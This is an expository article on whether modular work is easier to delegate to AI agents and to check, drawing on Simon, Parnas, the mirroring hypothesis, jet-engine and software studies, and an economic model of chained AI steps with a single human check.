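# Whether modular work is easier to delegate to AI agents and to check

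## What does it mean for work to be modular?

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that people can make, change or replace separately. Engineers apply the idea to machines and computer programs, and students of organisations apply it to work. For example, a publisher can send page proofs to a freelance indexer because the indexer needs little else to do the job. The idea has a new use now that AI models can carry out long tasks with tools. When work already comes in separable parts, with a written statement of what each part must do, people might find it easier to hand to an AI system and might find the results easier to check. A piece of work can have either of these advantages without the other.

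On the podcast The Innovation Show, Kim Clark, who wrote the book *Design Rules* with his Harvard colleague Carliss Baldwin, gave plugs and sockets as an everyday example of modularity. A lamp is a module, meaning a part whose elements depend heavily on one another and little on elements outside it. A heavier shade may need a wider base, but neither affects the wiring in the wall. A module's interface is what other parts may assume about it, which for the lamp is its plug and electrical rating. A specification states what a piece of work must achieve, and is made before the work is done or separately from it. The lamp's specification might require enough light to read by, and a lamp that fits the socket could still fail to meet it.

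Coupling is the degree to which a change in one part may force changes in others. The coupling between a lamp and a house is low, but never quite zero. For example, installing a dimmer switch on the wall will make some LED bulbs flicker, even though the plug fits and the voltage is right. If this isn't marked on the lamp or the dimmer, it is a latent dependency, which is a real dependency between parts that no interface or document records.

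### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

The best-known account of why dividing something into parts helps is Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Both build watches of about 1,000 parts, and both are often interrupted by the telephone. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

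Suppose the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added. Tempus then finishes a watch fewer than 50 times in a million attempts. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch, but nine attempts in ten succeed. By Simon's rough calculation, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Exact arithmetic on the same assumptions gives about 2,000, because most of Hora's attempts reach the full ten parts and Simon counted only five. But the parable assumes that a finished subassembly stays finished, which is often untrue of real work. Hora never joins two sound pieces and finds that they don't work together.

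Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfect insulation in the outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and poor insulation between the cubicles inside each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room even out after a few hours, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

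Simon proposed that in the short run, each subsystem in a system of this kind behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, he argued, each depends on the others only in aggregate, so one thermometer in each room is enough to describe how the building behaves. To state this formally, he put the strengths of all the links in a square table, with the links inside each subsystem in a block on the diagonal. He required every entry outside the blocks to stay below some small number, epsilon.

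Applied to work, this suggests that two teams whose tasks are only weakly linked can work for a week without talking, and that a manager can follow each team through a summary. It also suggests that the weak links continue to have effects, so over a year one team's choices may have limited the other's. Whether a job counts as modular depends on how weak a link must be to be ignored, and for how long.

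### Parnas and information hiding

Simon explained why dividing a system into parts helps, but left open where a designer should divide it. David Parnas, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, took up that problem for software. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing the same small program. The program reads lines of text, makes new versions of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. From "cats chase mice" it also makes "chase mice cats" and "mice cats chase".

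The conventional division follows a flowchart. One module reads the lines into memory, and others generate the shifted versions, sort them and print them. A master module runs the rest in order. Each step uses tables that earlier steps left in memory, so every programmer has to know the layout of those tables, including how four characters are packed into each machine word.

In Parnas's alternative, one module stores the text, and the other modules access it through a short list of functions, one of which returns a given character of a given word in a given line. A decision to stop packing the characters in fours would require changing every module under the flowchart division, but only the line-storage module under the alternative. Parnas called the principle information hiding. Each module hides some design decision from the others, and its interface reveals as little as possible about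 its inner workings.

Both divisions have well-defined interfaces. The table formats in the flowchart version are exact, but they don't keep a change local because they expose the decision that is likely to change. Parnas also observed that the two programs might be identical once assembled into running code. They differ in how the designer divides the work, so he treated a module as a "responsibility assignment" rather than a piece of the program. This definition is useful for studying delegation because it bases modularity on the job that one party hands to another.

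Parnas's example is slight evidence. He estimated that a good programmer could write the whole system in a week or two, but he timed nobody, and he called his view that his preferred version is easier to understand a subjective judgment. He did establish, by inspection, how many modules each change would touch. His example also shows that a clear interface can specify too much. He acknowledged that the interface in his preferred version mistakenly specified an order for the shifted lines that the other modules did not need, which ruled out a design that would produce the lines already sorted.

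### Measuring coupling

Researchers can find the dependencies among six modules by inspection. For a system of thousands, they record the dependencies in a matrix with a row and a column for each element. Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The Mirroring Hypothesis*, define a technical dependency as a relationship in which a change to one component may require a change to another. The matrix therefore records possible effects.

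*Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) reduces such a matrix to one number, the propagation cost. This is the average share of a system's elements that a change to one element could affect, directly or indirectly. In the paper's six-element example, A depends on B and C, B depends on D, C depends on E, and E depends on F.

The calculation counts paths by length. Each element reaches itself, which fills six cells of the six-by-six matrix, and the five direct links fill five more. Multiplying the matrix of direct links by itself gives the three two-link paths (A to D, A to E and C to F), and multiplying by it again gives the only three-link path, from A to F. In total, 15 of the 36 cells are filled, so the propagation cost is 41.7%. Removing the link from C to E would reduce it to 30.6%.

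| Element | Depends directly on | Reaches, counting itself | Cells filled | Cells filled without the link from C to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | A, B, C, D, E, F | 6 | 4 |
| B | D | B, D | 2 | 2 |
| C | E | C, E, F | 3 | 1 |
| D | none | D | 1 | 1 |
| E | F | E, F | 2 | 2 |
| F | none | F | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 15 of 36 (41.7%) | 11 of 36 (30.6%) |

Removing that link empties four cells, because both A and C reach E and F through it. Removing the link from B to D would empty only two and leave the propagation cost at 36.1%. The position of a link can matter more than the number of links, in real programs too. MacCormack and colleagues measured dependency by calls between source files and found propagation costs from about 7% in versions of the Linux operating system to 54% in the spreadsheet program StarCalc. Gnumeric, a rival spreadsheet, had a slightly higher density of direct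 links than StarCalc (1.6% of possible links against 1.4%) but less than half its propagation cost, at 24%.

The single figure is an average over the matrix, so it doesn't show a difference between elements that matters for delegation. In the example, A depends on every other element, so whoever works on A may need to know about the whole system, but a mistake there wouldn't spread because nothing depends on A. Someone working on F can ignore the other five elements, but a careless change could cause problems in E, C and A.

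Function calls are also only one kind of dependency. Two files may both assume that dates put the day before the month, but if neither calls the other, a matrix of calls will show no link between them. Some researchers therefore infer dependencies from maintenance records, by looking at which files programmers tend to change together. This can reveal hidden dependencies, but only after somebody has had to deal with them, and MacCormack and colleagues note that projects do not keep such records consistently. Work outside software usually has no code to scan, so somebody has to ask the people who do the job what they need from whom, and they may not be aware of all of it. Most companies have never mapped the tasks and transfers in their workflows, but according to The Innovation Show, Baldwin thinks that AI agents are themselves modules and that companies will have to do this mapping to use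 them well.

### Three properties under one name

Writers use "modularity" to mean different things. *What exactly is Product Modularity?*, a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, concludes that the concept covers a bundle of product characteristics. Three of these need to be distinguished when considering how work is delegated and checked: few dependencies between the parts, written interfaces, and a usable test of each part.

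The modules in Parnas's flowchart division have written interfaces but many dependencies. The rooms in Simon's building have few dependencies, though nobody wrote an interface for the heat that passes between them. Another of Simon's examples shows the effect of being able to test each part separately. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, and a burglar who tries combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 500. The correct setting for one dial doesn't depend on the others in either safe, so the two are equally modular when judged by dependencies. Nearly all the savings come from the click, which lets him check each dial separately.

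Some definitions of modularity already require that the work can be checked. The Christensen Institute's *Modularity Theory* names three conditions for a modular interface: the parties know which attributes of a component matter, they can measure those attributes, and no unpredictable interdependencies cross the boundary. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Standards lead to modularity*, a trade article, likewise requires a modular design to set standards for testing modules. These requirements are sensible for a firm that buys parts from a supplier, but they can't help us find out whether modular work is easier to check, because they make the answer yes by definition.

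The properties should also be kept apart because they may have different effects. *Does Modularity Coordinate?*, a study of software platforms, distinguishes low dependency, interfaces, and design rules that constrain how outside developers build their apps. It argues that interfaces can replace coordination between people, while design rules leave room for conflicting readings that people must then discuss. If that is right, adding written rules to a job could increase the conversation it needs. So it is better to use "modular" to mean few dependencies between parts, as in the definition above, and to treat interfaces and tests as things that modular work may or may not have.

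### Delegation, verification and the two claims

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Delegation means giving an agent responsibility for producing a result without directing each step. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) stresses that delegation involves more than dividing up a task, because it also transfers authority and raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. Verification, or checking, means finding out whether the delegated work meets its requirements. An oracle is anything that can decide whether a result is correct, such as a test suite, a reference program or a proof checker.

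Some work is modular but hard to check, and other work is easy to check but not modular. Tomašev and colleagues give the design of a compelling logo as a task whose success is largely a matter of preference. A logo depends on little else in a company, and a manager can delegate it with a one-paragraph brief, but there is no oracle for testing whether it is right. Changing how characters are packed in Parnas's flowchart program requires changing every module, so the job does not split into independent pieces. The result is still simple to check by running the old and new programs on the same lines and comparing the printed lists, with the old program as the oracle.

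For this subject, delegation is safe when a check catches errors before they do harm, so the definition includes timing. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the traits of a task, and they contrast drafting an email with sending one. A reviewer who finds an error in the draft prevents the harm, but an equally accurate check an hour after the agent has sent the email is too late to do so.

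Prior modularity might predict both what people can delegate and what they can verify, but these are separate claims. The first is that, among jobs of similar difficulty, agents will succeed more often at those that already divide into parts with few dependencies between them. The second is that a checker will find errors in those jobs more reliably or with less effort. Success at the delegated task is evidence for the first claim but weak evidence about the second, because an agent may do good work that nobody can check, and a checker may reliably detect that an agent has failed.

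The word "prior" is there to avoid circular reasoning. Tomašev and colleagues propose contract-first decomposition, which *DelegateEval* (2026), a paper on evaluating agent platforms, summarises as splitting a task repeatedly until a test, a proof or another suitable mechanism can establish that each part is complete. This may well be good practice, but it divides the work according to what can be checked, so the parts are bound to be checkable. The claims are more interesting for work that people divided long before they had an agent in mind.

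"Predicts" is also a weaker word than "determines". Structure predicts delegation if knowing a job's structure improves a forecast of whether an agent can take it over, and determines delegation if nothing else could change the answer. Earlier researchers on firms were careful about this distinction. The mirroring hypothesis predicts that ties between people will match the technical dependencies in their work, but Colfer and Baldwin point out that it does not specify which causes the other. Baldwin likewise argues that technology alone does not determine where one firm hands work to another, because the firms' strategies and knowledge also affect this.

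Modular code may also be older, better documented and better tested than tangled code, and any of these could explain why agents do better on it. One tightly coupled job that agents do well, with a result that people can check, is enough to refute the claim that modularity determines whether work can be delegated and checked. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that modularity predicts this. Refuting that would require comparing many jobs and finding that their structure added nothing to a forecast based on their difficulty, documentation and tests.

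## Has modularity predicted how people divide and outsource work?

Researchers have studied how people divide work for more than fifty years. If modularity predicts delegation, these studies should show that people whose tasks depend on each other tend to work closely together, and that firms tend to outsource tasks that depend little on other tasks.

### Conway's law

In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), the computer scientist Melvin Conway argued that any organisation that designs a system will copy its own lines of communication in the design's structure. The *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the paper, Conway later recalled, because he had not proved his thesis. Fred Brooks, who wrote *The Mythical Man-Month*, named the idea Conway's law.

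Conway's argument starts from a diagram of the system, with a point for each subsystem and a line between any two that communicate. If a line joins two subsystems, the groups that designed them had to talk to agree on an interface. Groups whose subsystems aren't joined had nothing to negotiate. A diagram of who talks to whom will therefore have the same shape as the system diagram, or a simpler version of it if one group designed several subsystems. In Conway's example, a research contractor assigned five people to write a compiler for the programming language COBOL and three to write one for ALGOL. (A compiler translates a program into instructions that a machine can run.) The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

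The *Harvard Business Review*'s objection was reasonable, since two compilers prove little, and Conway admitted in a footnote that his claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation. The argument also fails for latent dependencies, because two groups can build parts that affect each other without either group knowing it. But Conway also wrote that every time a manager delegates a task and narrows somebody's scope, the range of designs that the organisation can pursue narrows too. If so, a system may be modular because separate groups built it, and its structure partly reflects an earlier decision about who would do what.

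James Thompson, an organisation theorist, had reasoned in the opposite direction a year earlier. According to Colfer and Baldwin, Thompson took the dependencies among tasks as given and advised managers to group together the people whose tasks depended most on each other.

### The mirroring hypothesis

The mirroring hypothesis covers both Conway's argument and Thompson's. Colfer and Baldwin state it as a comparison of two matrices. The first shows which tasks depend on which. The second has the same rows and columns, with the person responsible for each task on the diagonal and a mark wherever two of these people share an organisational tie, such as a channel of communication, a workplace or an employer. The hypothesis predicts that the two matrices will have entries in the same cells. For example, if Alice, Bob and Carol do tasks 1, 2 and 3, and the only dependency is of task 2 on task 1,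 then Alice and Bob should share a tie, and Carol should share none with either of them.

Colfer and Baldwin explain mirroring as a way to save scarce cognitive resources. People with interdependent tasks run into problems that neither can solve alone, so they need to talk and to have some way of settling disagreements. Talking takes time and attention, and an organisation wastes less of both if its ties match the dependencies between tasks. This can happen without planning, because people make contacts where problems keep arising and let other contacts lapse.

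This reasoning also limits the hypothesis. A system simple enough for one person to understand doesn't need mirroring, and neither does a dependency that people already understand well, because they can replace the conversation with a rule or a standard. For outsourcing, the reasoning implies that a separate firm can do a task with few outside dependencies, because such a task needs few ties of any kind, including a shared employer.

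### What studies of firms found

Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies. In 68 of them, researchers looked at whether ties and dependencies went together, and in the other 74 they looked at how well organisations performed. The table shows the results of the first group.

| What the researchers studied | Studies | Mirrored | Partly mirrored | Not mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries over time | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
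| Teams within a firm | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 17 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Management of knowledge | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances and consortia | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| All studies of firms | 50 | 35 (70%) | 11 (22%) | 4 (8%) |
| Open collaborative projects | 18 | 5 (28%) | 3 (17%) | 10 (56%) |

The studies of buyers and suppliers are the most relevant to delegation. In 13 of the 17, firms tended to outsource the more modular components. The seven industry studies also show the order of events, which a correlation can't. In all seven, a more modular design appeared first and the industry then broke up into specialised firms. This happened to computer makers after IBM introduced the System/360, the first modular computer system. The reverse can also happen. One of the studies of performance describes how the Japanese company Shimano introduced a superior integrated drive train for bicycles,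 after which demand for modular parts disappeared and the specialist firms left the business.

A count like this gives a small study the same weight as a large one, and Colfer and Baldwin acknowledge that their classification was subjective. Their sample is also skewed towards engineering, including 39 studies of software, 19 of cars and 15 of semiconductors, but only one of healthcare and one of professional services. So the review provides good evidence that modularity has predicted the division of labour in engineering, but very little about work like law or accounting.

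### Why open-source projects are different

Most of the open collaborative projects in the review produced open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and change, and which volunteers often write. Mirroring failed in 10 of the 18 studies of these projects, and the evidence for it in the other eight is weaker than the table suggests. Colfer and Baldwin counted five as mirrored, but four of those showed only that the code was modular and fairly easy to understand. Only one showed that interdependence went together with communication.

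In five of the ten unmirrored cases, short-lived groups worked interdependently in brief bursts. In four others, a core of committed developers worked on many modules at once. (Colfer and Baldwin considered the tenth study flawed.) On FreeBSD, a free operating system, developers in different parts of the world changed the same module on the same day.

Colfer and Baldwin's explanation is that digital tools can coordinate people who have no direct ties. A contributor can inspect the current code, submit a change and see its effects, and somebody can restore the earlier version if the change does damage. The next contributor can then learn from the code most of what a colleague would have had to explain. Biologists call this kind of coordination in social insects stigmergy. It requires each task to be independent enough for a contributor to choose what to do without exchanging information with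 anybody else. Modularity therefore still affects whether a stranger can make a change, even if it no longer predicts who talks to whom.

The 56% probably overstates the failure of the hypothesis. The short-lived groups communicated intensively while they lasted, and Colfer and Baldwin conclude that their behaviour shows how easily people can now form temporary ties, more than it contradicts mirroring. *Causal symmetrization as an empirical signature of operational autonomy in complex systems* (2025), which draws on the histories of 50 systems, proposes a different explanation, that the established interfaces in mature open-source projects filter contributions and thereby do the job that managers do in firms.

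### The same product from two kinds of organisation

MacCormack and colleagues tested the hypothesis at a coarser scale. They compared programs that do the same job but come from different kinds of organisation, without tracing the ties inside each project. In each comparison, one program came from a large, scattered community of volunteers and the other from a small team that worked together, usually at one firm. If products mirror the organisations that make them, the community's program should be more modular. They measured this by propagation cost, which is lower for more modular programs.

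| Type of program | Community's program | Propagation cost | Close-knit team's program | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% |
| Operating system (larger) | Linux | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% |
| Operating system (smaller) | Linux | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% |
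| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% |

The community's program was more modular in all five types of program, with a sixfold gap in personal finance. If organisation made no difference, the chance of this result would be about 3%.

Five types of program is still a small sample, and the evidence covers only software. Firms seldom let outsiders see their source code, so MacCormack and colleagues mostly had to use programs that a firm had developed privately and later released. They matched programs by purpose and approximate size, but did not test whether the two programs in a pair had the same functions. Solaris had nearly twice as many files as the version of Linux they compared it with, so they added XNU, the core of Apple's Mac operating system. Open-source projects also tend to start when a type of product is already mature, so their designers may have learned from earlier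 programs.

Gnumeric has by far the highest propagation cost among the community programs. MacCormack and colleagues investigated and found that one person had made almost 40% of its recorded changes and four people about 70%. The top four contributors to the Apache web server, an open-source program with a propagation cost below 1%, had made less than 25%. MacCormack and colleagues concluded that Gnumeric's developers were closer to a tight-knit team, which would fit the hypothesis. This is weaker support than the pairs provide, because the researchers looked for an explanation only after seeing the odd result.

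Gnumeric also shows how hard it is to tell cause from effect. Its contributors fell from more than 50 a year to between 10 and 15. MacCormack and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have stayed away because they had to understand so much of the program before they could safely change any of it, which would make the small team a result of the tangled code.

They offer three explanations for the overall pattern. People who rarely meet may create fewer connections between their modules, designers may keep code modular on purpose so that strangers can contribute, or volunteers may choose projects that are already modular. Modularity makes delegation easier in the last two explanations, but in the first it is a result of delegation. All three would make modularity a useful predictor of who can share the work. But making its software more modular would help a company delegate only if one of the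 last two is true, and the matched pairs can't establish that.

### Inside a jet engine

In *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (2004), Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles filled in both matrices for one project, a large commercial aircraft engine made by Pratt & Whitney. The engine had 54 components, each with its own design team. Design experts told the researchers which components depended on which, and team members reported whom they had asked for technical information.

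The two matrices agreed in 90% of their cells, but most of this agreement came from pairs of components that had no interface and whose teams had no contact. Where one component depended on another, its team consulted the other team in 349 of 569 cases (61%), compared with 74 of 2,293 cases (3%) where the experts saw no dependency. The dependencies therefore predicted contact very well, although the teams had no direct contact about 220 of the known interfaces (39%).

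Some of these gaps were harmless because a team could get what it needed through a third team in its own group. Teams also left only 28% of the strong interfaces, which mattered most, unattended, compared with 47% of the weak ones. However, at the boundaries between the engine's eight major systems, such as the fan and the combustion chamber, teams left 52% of interfaces unattended and were no more likely to attend to strong ones than weak ones. Engineers confirmed in later interviews that they had mistaken many strong interfaces across these boundaries for weak ones.

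The experts' matrix did not predict 74 of the contacts, and through some of these the teams found dependencies that the experts had missed. A turbine team, for example, realised that a test planned for the fan would send high loads through the whole engine, and arranged to meet the fan's designers. According to Sosa and colleagues, many of the unpredicted contacts between the more modular systems concerned interfaces that the experts had not identified.

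This evidence comes from one engine at one company, where managers had grouped the teams to match the engine's structure from the start, so a good deal of mirroring was to be expected. Research on air conditioners tests the idea across firms. Cabigiosu and Camuffo, in *Beyond the “Mirroring” Hypothesis* (2012), studied 100 components and the relationships through which three manufacturers bought them. Buyers and suppliers shared less information about loosely coupled components, as the hypothesis predicts, but only when the component's design was stable. Furlan, Cabigiosu and Camuffo (2014), in *When the mirror gets misted up*, found that mirroring broke down in the same industry for components whose technology was changing, with buyers and suppliers still sharing information even about highly modular parts. A modular structure seems to reduce the need for communication only while people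 can rely on the interfaces to stay the same.

### What carries over to AI agents

Colfer and Baldwin note that people may assign tasks to machines, but they were looking for ties between people, so they would count tending the machine as a person's task. An AI agent would be represented in their second matrix only by the person who supervises it. Their results therefore can't show directly which work agents can take over, and any lesson for AI has to come from the reasons for mirroring.

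*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026), a paper on designing organisations of AI agents, sensibly recommends identifying the constraint that made a practice necessary in human organisations, and checking whether agents face it too, before copying the practice. The paper lists limited attention and interdependence among the constraints that people and agents share, but employment, status and careers don't automatically carry over to agents.

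By this rule, much of the case for keeping interdependent work inside one firm looks weaker when AI agents do the work. A common employer gives people a way to settle disputes and discourages them from stealing or hoarding knowledge. Copies of the same AI model have no careers to protect, and a shared workplace matters little for them. An operator can also easily start ten copies of an agent and give each the same documents and project history, which no firm can do with ten employees.

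But each copy can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes this limit as directly analogous to the limits on human reasoning that led Simon to study hierarchy. The limit matters because the case for mirroring assumes that cognitive resources are scarce. If a tightly coupled job fits within one agent's context window, it doesn't need to be divided, much like a simple system that one person can handle. If it doesn't fit, somebody has to decide where to divide it, and the dependencies matter again. So modularity should predict delegation best for jobs that are too large for one agent, though some of those jobs may fit within a year.

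Agents working on shared code also have more in common with open-source volunteers than with engineers at Pratt & Whitney. They can read the current state of the code, change it, run it and undo the change. If Colfer and Baldwin are right about stigmergy, agents will need few direct ties when their tasks are independent enough and will run into trouble otherwise.

There is little direct evidence on this for AI agents so far. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026) warns against giving agents job titles such as product manager and having them pass messages down a hierarchy, because information gets lost in each message. It calls the result a "phantom bureaucracy", though it accepts human-style structures where people must hold somebody accountable. In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), researchers simulated a consultancy whose agents emailed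 each other, and found that changing how many colleagues each agent could contact made little difference to the scores of the firm's proposals. This suggests that ties may matter less among agents than among people, but the evidence comes from a single simulated firm. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) hypothesizes that delegation to agents helps explain which parts of a program change together, even after accounting for human communication, and proposes to test this.

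### Dividing work and checking it

These studies are about dividing work, and their data are mostly contacts between teams, purchasing decisions and calls between files. A manufacturer might outsource a modular component because it can test the part on delivery, because it trusts the supplier, or because the supplier charges less. Any of these reasons would count equally towards the 13 of 17 studies in which modularity was associated with outsourcing, but only the first involves verification.

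Data on quality wouldn't settle the matter either. *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality*, a study of vehicle development at a large car company, measures quality by warranty repairs. A car may need few repairs because engineers made few mistakes or because inspectors caught a lot of them.

The studies of knowledge management in Colfer and Baldwin's review suggest that delegating work and judging it have different requirements. In four of the six, firms kept up their knowledge of technologies well beyond the tasks they did themselves. Companies that build complex products from other firms' components had outsourced the work on those components, but they still needed to understand them to coordinate the whole. The review doesn't report whether this knowledge helped them catch their suppliers' errors, though a buyer without it would probably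 have missed the subtler ones.

The jet engine project is the clearest case of delegation that succeeded by the usual standards but left faults that were found late. Sosa and colleagues report that the project set new industry standards for speed and cost of development. But in two cases, teams from different modular systems failed to deal with a strong interface between their components. One failure put excessive loads on the hardware in early tests, and the company had to redesign the affected components and rebuild the test engines. The other shortened the life of a critical component, and nobody discovered it until the first engines had entered service.

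## Does the structure of a workflow predict which parts AI performs?

The studies of human firms don't show which steps of a job people give to AI. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) built an economic model of that choice. They treat a workflow as a fixed sequence of steps, all necessary for the product, and work out where a firm would use AI to minimise its labour costs. They then compare the model's predictions with records of how people use AI.

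### One check at the end of a chain

Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. In the model, each step is manual, augmented or automated. A person does a manual step without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks the output. In an automated step, AI's output goes into the next step unchecked.

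Suppose the data scientist defines the question herself, asks an AI agent for a report that answers it, and reads only the finished report. The agent finds the data, builds the analysis, and drafts the report. The first two steps are automated and the drafting is augmented. Together the three steps form an AI chain, a series of consecutive steps done by AI in which a human checks only the output of the last. An augmented step on its own also counts as a chain.

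*Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) says that people who delegate a coding task to Gas Town, a framework for running a fleet of coding agents, do not intend to review the result line by line.

The cost of a chain follows from a short formula. Let *t* be the time a person needs to prompt the AI and check the last step's output once, and let *q₁*, *q₂* and so on be the chances that AI gets each step right. If failures at different steps are independent, one attempt at the whole chain succeeds with probability *q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ*. The person keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, so:

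expected time = *t* ÷ (*q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ*)

For example, suppose one round of prompting and checking takes ten minutes and AI gets each step right nine times in ten. One step then takes 11.1 minutes on average. Three steps take 13.7 minutes if they are chained and checked together, but 33.3 if each is checked separately. A longer chain is more likely to fail, but each attempt still needs only one check.

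### Why AI may get a step that a person does better

In ordinary economic reasoning, a firm gives each step to whoever does it at the lowest cost. Demirer and colleagues use three consecutive steps to show how this rule can fail when steps form a chain.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI, step checked separately | Cheaper on its own |
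|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 | Person |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 | Person |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 | AI |

If the firm decides on each step separately, a person does the first two steps and AI does the third, for a total expected time of 35.4. If AI does all three in a chain, the expected time is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. The firm therefore gives AI the second step, even though a person does that step in about half the time AI takes.

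This is because the first step is slow to do by hand and just as slow to check, but AI almost always gets it right. The firm saves most by letting AI do it unchecked, which is possible only if AI also does the next step. If a person did the first step, chaining the other two would take 14.8, while doing the second by hand and using AI for the third would take 10.4, so the firm would keep the second step manual. The same step can therefore go to AI in one workflow and to a person in another, depending on the steps next to it.

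The saving depends entirely on having only one check. If a person had to check each step's output separately, giving all three steps to AI would take 42.4, more than the original 35.4. The model also assumes that checking the last output takes no longer when AI has done the earlier steps too. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that a longer chain might need a longer check, but argue that adding a step would still save time if the extra checking took less time than doing that step separately.

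A more serious simplification is the assumption that the worker recognises every failure. About three in four attempts at this chain fail, and the formula has no term for a bad report that looks fine. In practice, a check at the end can miss errors made earlier. The model therefore predicts where firms will delegate if verification works, but it doesn't test whether verification works.

### The fragmentation index

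If chains save checks, AI should be more useful where the steps that suit it are next to each other. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two easy steps and two hard ones. An easy step takes 8 units by hand or 6 to check, and AI gets it right 70% of the time. A hard step takes 6 units by hand or 3.5 to check, and AI gets it right 30% of the time. If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm does best without AI, and the work takes 28 units. If the same four steps are arranged with the easy ones together, AI does both easy steps in a chain and the total falls to about 24.2.

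The paper summarises how a workflow is arranged in a fragmentation index. The theoretical version assumes a manager who can foresee which steps AI would get right at the first attempt. The manager chains each unbroken run of successes, or does the run by hand if that takes less time than a check, and does every other step in the cheapest way available. The index is the expected cost of this plan. With the time for one check set to 1, the paper proves that the index is always between 0.125 and 1.25 times the lowest cost a real firm could achieve. This tenfold range makes the index only a rough guide to cost, but it is much easier to calculate than the best plan.

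For real workflows, they use a simpler version that requires only the order of the steps and a judgement of which ones suit AI. It counts the separate tasks that a person would still have if AI did every suitable step, and divides by the total number of steps. Each block of adjacent suitable steps counts as one task because it needs one check. If a workflow has *m* steps, of which *k* suit AI and form *r* blocks, the index is (*m* − *k* + *r*) ÷ *m*. Here are four ways to arrange eight steps of which four suit AI:

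| Order of steps (A suits AI, H does not) | Blocks of suitable steps | Fragmentation index |
|---|---|---|
| A A A A H H H H | 1 | 5/8 |
| A A H H A A H H | 2 | 6/8 |
| A A H A H A H H | 3 | 7/8 |
| A H A H A H A H | 4 | 8/8 = 1 |

AI can do half the steps in every row. In the top row, a person does the other four steps and checks one output. In the bottom row, the person also does four steps but has to check four outputs, so they still have eight things to do.

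The arrangement of steps matters most when AI is good at some and bad at others. If AI could do nothing, a person would do every step, whatever their order, and if AI never failed, it could do the whole workflow as a single chain. Between these extremes, a small improvement in AI can cause a large change in which steps it performs, so a forecast based on the workflow's structure could be right for a long time and then suddenly be wrong. Demirer and colleagues give a two-step example in which AI quality is the chance of completing a task of standard difficulty. The firm uses no AI below 50%, gives it only the easy step between 50% and about 92%, and chains both steps above that.

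### What records of AI use show

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues used the tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, as the steps. They identified which tasks AI could do from human ratings. To identify which it was doing, they used Anthropic's Economic Index, which matches conversations with its model Claude to O\*NET tasks. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they had a language model put each occupation's tasks in sequence.

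Demirer and colleagues also used the American Productivity & Quality Center's Process Classification Framework, in which practitioners have documented business processes in the order they carry them out. It records the order of work better than O\*NET but AI use less well, because the researchers had to give each step the labels of the most similar O\*NET task. This left only 4% of steps marked as done by AI, compared with 13% in O\*NET.

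In O\*NET, the average run of consecutive tasks done by AI was 1.45 tasks long, longer than in random rearrangements of the same tasks. In the business processes, the average was 1.16 steps, also longer than chance would produce. Most runs, however, contain only one task.

The researchers next compared similar tasks in different occupations. Without controls for the type of occupation or activity, a task was 11 percentage points more likely to be done by AI if AI also did the task just before it, and the same was true for the task just after it. Some of this difference arises because certain occupations and activities suit AI better. Controlling for the occupational group or the type of activity reduced the difference to 4 to 6 points for each neighbouring task. Tasks two places away made no detectable difference, as one would expect if chains are short.

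The fragmentation index gave mixed results. The table shows how many standard deviations the share of steps done by AI changed when each measure rose by one standard deviation. The ranges cover three versions of the analysis.

| | 872 O\*NET occupations | 525 business process groups |
|---|---|---|
| Larger share of steps that suit AI | +0.39 to +0.49 | +0.28 to +0.42 |
| Higher fragmentation index | −0.01 to −0.09 (not detectable) | −0.26 to −0.35 |

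In the business processes, the arrangement of suitable steps was about as informative as their number. In O\*NET occupations, it added nothing detectable. Demirer and colleagues explain that an index of order works best where people recorded the order and a language model didn't have to infer it. This is plausible, because one misplaced task can break up a block. But they also found that their sequencing method recovered known orders to a substantial degree, and the same inferred sequences were good enough to reveal the effect of neighbouring tasks. The result for business processes should therefore count as evidence about those processes, and not yet about jobs in general.

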